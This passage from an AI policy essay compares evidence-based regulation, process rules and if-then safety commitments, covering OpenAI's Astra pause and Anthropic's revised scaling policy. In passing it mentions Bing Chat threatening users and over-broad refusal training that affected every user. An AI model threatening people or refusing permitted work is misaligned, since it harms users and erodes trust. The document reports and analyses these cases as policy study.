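Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and repair, and offers much less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. It can also take longer to build than a restriction takes to impose, as the slow repairs under Project Glasswing showed. Restrictions and resilience can support each other, as when withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix flaws.

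### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Many critics of early AI rules want evidence before governments act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

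Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before acting can prevent people from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

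Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

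One paper lists 15 preparatory measures, including a register of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policies, and requiring incident reports commits a government to very little. Casado's position is harder to reconcile with early reporting rules, because he would delay any new regime until the marginal risk is known, and companies hold much of the information about that risk.

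A process rule stays cheap only if it is also narrow and clear, so Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about cost. They call the harm from covering the wrong company "practically negligible" because it amounts to some extra paperwork. That is reasonable for a rule that applies to a handful of large developers. But the EU's high-risk duties are also mostly about process, and they became a heavy burden because they covered many companies and the standards were missing.

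### Promises with a trigger

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. The protections therefore come early if the danger does, and someone who thinks it will never come has to accept little more than the expense of testing.

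Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The precautions apply once a model could guide someone without relevant expertise well enough that an attempt to make and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The developer could then offer the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it and the developer stored the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

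Nobody can test that trigger directly, since that would involve making real weapons. Evaluators could give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most evaluators use simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the trigger, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when tests show that a model is getting close, which leaves a margin for error.

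He also says the method is better suited to sudden, preventable disasters than to harms that build up through many small incidents. Companies are unlikely to keep voluntary promises when they see a large commercial opportunity, so he expected regulation to take over eventually. In the meantime, companies could include an escape clause in their promises, letting them carry on if a less careful rival was about to overtake them.

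### What happened when companies reached their triggers

Since late 2023, OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has committed the company to stop developing any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous skill until it has better safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

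Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause that followed as OpenAI's first over safety concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The promise did restrain OpenAI, which acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, less than four weeks before the proof came. It worked less well for planning. A company is supposed to use a trigger to decide which safeguards to build before it needs them, but OpenAI still had to build much of the protection in a hurry, even though it had known about this trigger for more than two and a half years.

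OpenAI has also changed its triggers. It had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 it said it might release one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, with Astra at the threshold. OpenAI says the new version will extend the old one, but outsiders should compare the two carefully, because a company has the strongest motive to weaken a trigger just as it reaches it.

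In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had required stricter safeguards at each of several capability levels, and a halt if the safeguards weren't ready. The company replaced these requirements with public goals that it grades itself on, and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

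In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he pushed for the change partly because nobody could tell when a model had crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic turned on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a company that stopped development on such evidence would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

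The promise also made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached the next level, it would have had to slow down or stop unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Some of the required safeguards were also not achievable. People generally took the higher levels to require protecting the model weights against government hackers, and RAND had judged the strongest form of that protection "currently not possible".

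The third level had gone better, because its target was difficult but achievable. It pushed Anthropic to build classifiers that resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have done this so well, but he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

Many readers were angry in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing if it could change the policy whenever it liked: "That's not how commitments work." He also said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as binding. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected big revisions and that his earlier writing had included escape clauses.

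Karnofsky is right that a badly chosen trigger can do harm, but the critics have identified the drawback of fixing it this way. Anthropic's promise was easy to make because the company could withdraw it, which is also why it gave the public little protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was at least the sixth version in under three years.

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI paused for two weeks because of one, though that may not count as significant. In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, nine months after dropping the promise to do so.

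Sarma and colleagues would use triggers to start a review rather than an automatic response. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people argued about what each one meant. Under their approach, governments would have to reconsider any plan that assumed slow progress if, for example, AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research.

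OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Nobody would need to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but developers would have to do the paperwork every time, even for models that turn out to be harmless.

### Where each measure falls

The kind of precaution is only a rough guide to how much it burdens people. California's SB 53 is a law, but it mostly requires paperwork from a few large companies, so it burdens far fewer people than Fable 5's first biology filter did.

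| Measure | Kind | What kept the cost down or drove it up |
|---|---|---|
| Making and storing swine flu vaccine (proposed in 1976) | Knowledge and capacity | Would have left the decision to vaccinate for later |
| Project Glasswing's search for software flaws | Knowledge and capacity | Helps against any attacker, but gave maintainers more reports than they could handle |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Knowledge and capacity | Leaves harmless work alone, but needs a lot of computing power |
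| OpenAI's promise to stop at "Critical" | Promise with a trigger | Cost little until August 2026, then forced a rush |
| Anthropic's former promise to pause | Promise with a trigger | Unclear thresholds, unachievable safeguards and rivals who had not agreed to stop |
| Withholding GPT-2 | Easily reversed restriction | Weaker versions were available, and it ended after nine months |
| Keeping Claude back in 2022 | Easily reversed restriction | Anthropic lost its chance to be first, and a rival went ahead |
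| Withholding Mythos Preview | Easily reversed restriction | Denied most people all of the model's skills because of one |
| Training models to refuse | Easily reversed restriction | Affected every user and had a vague target, but developers could correct it in the next model |
| Fable 5's first biology filter | Easily reversed restriction | Blocked almost all biology, but only for about eight weeks |
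| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research | Easily reversed restriction | Affected few requests, but nobody could tell which |
| ChatGPT's parental controls and break reminders | Easily reversed restriction | Barely inconvenience most users |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Easily reversed restriction | Short, but rivals don't share it |
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | Easily reversed restriction | Covered a whole country, but had clear conditions for ending |
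| SB 53 in California | Duty that is hard to reverse | Light duties for a few companies, with a yearly review of whom it covers |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Duty that is hard to reverse | Few developers, who had a code of practice to follow |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Duty that is hard to reverse | Many companies and no finished standards, and it took a new law to postpone them |
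| Vaccinating 40 million Americans in 1976 | Action that nobody could reverse | Reached a large population before there was any sign of an epidemic |
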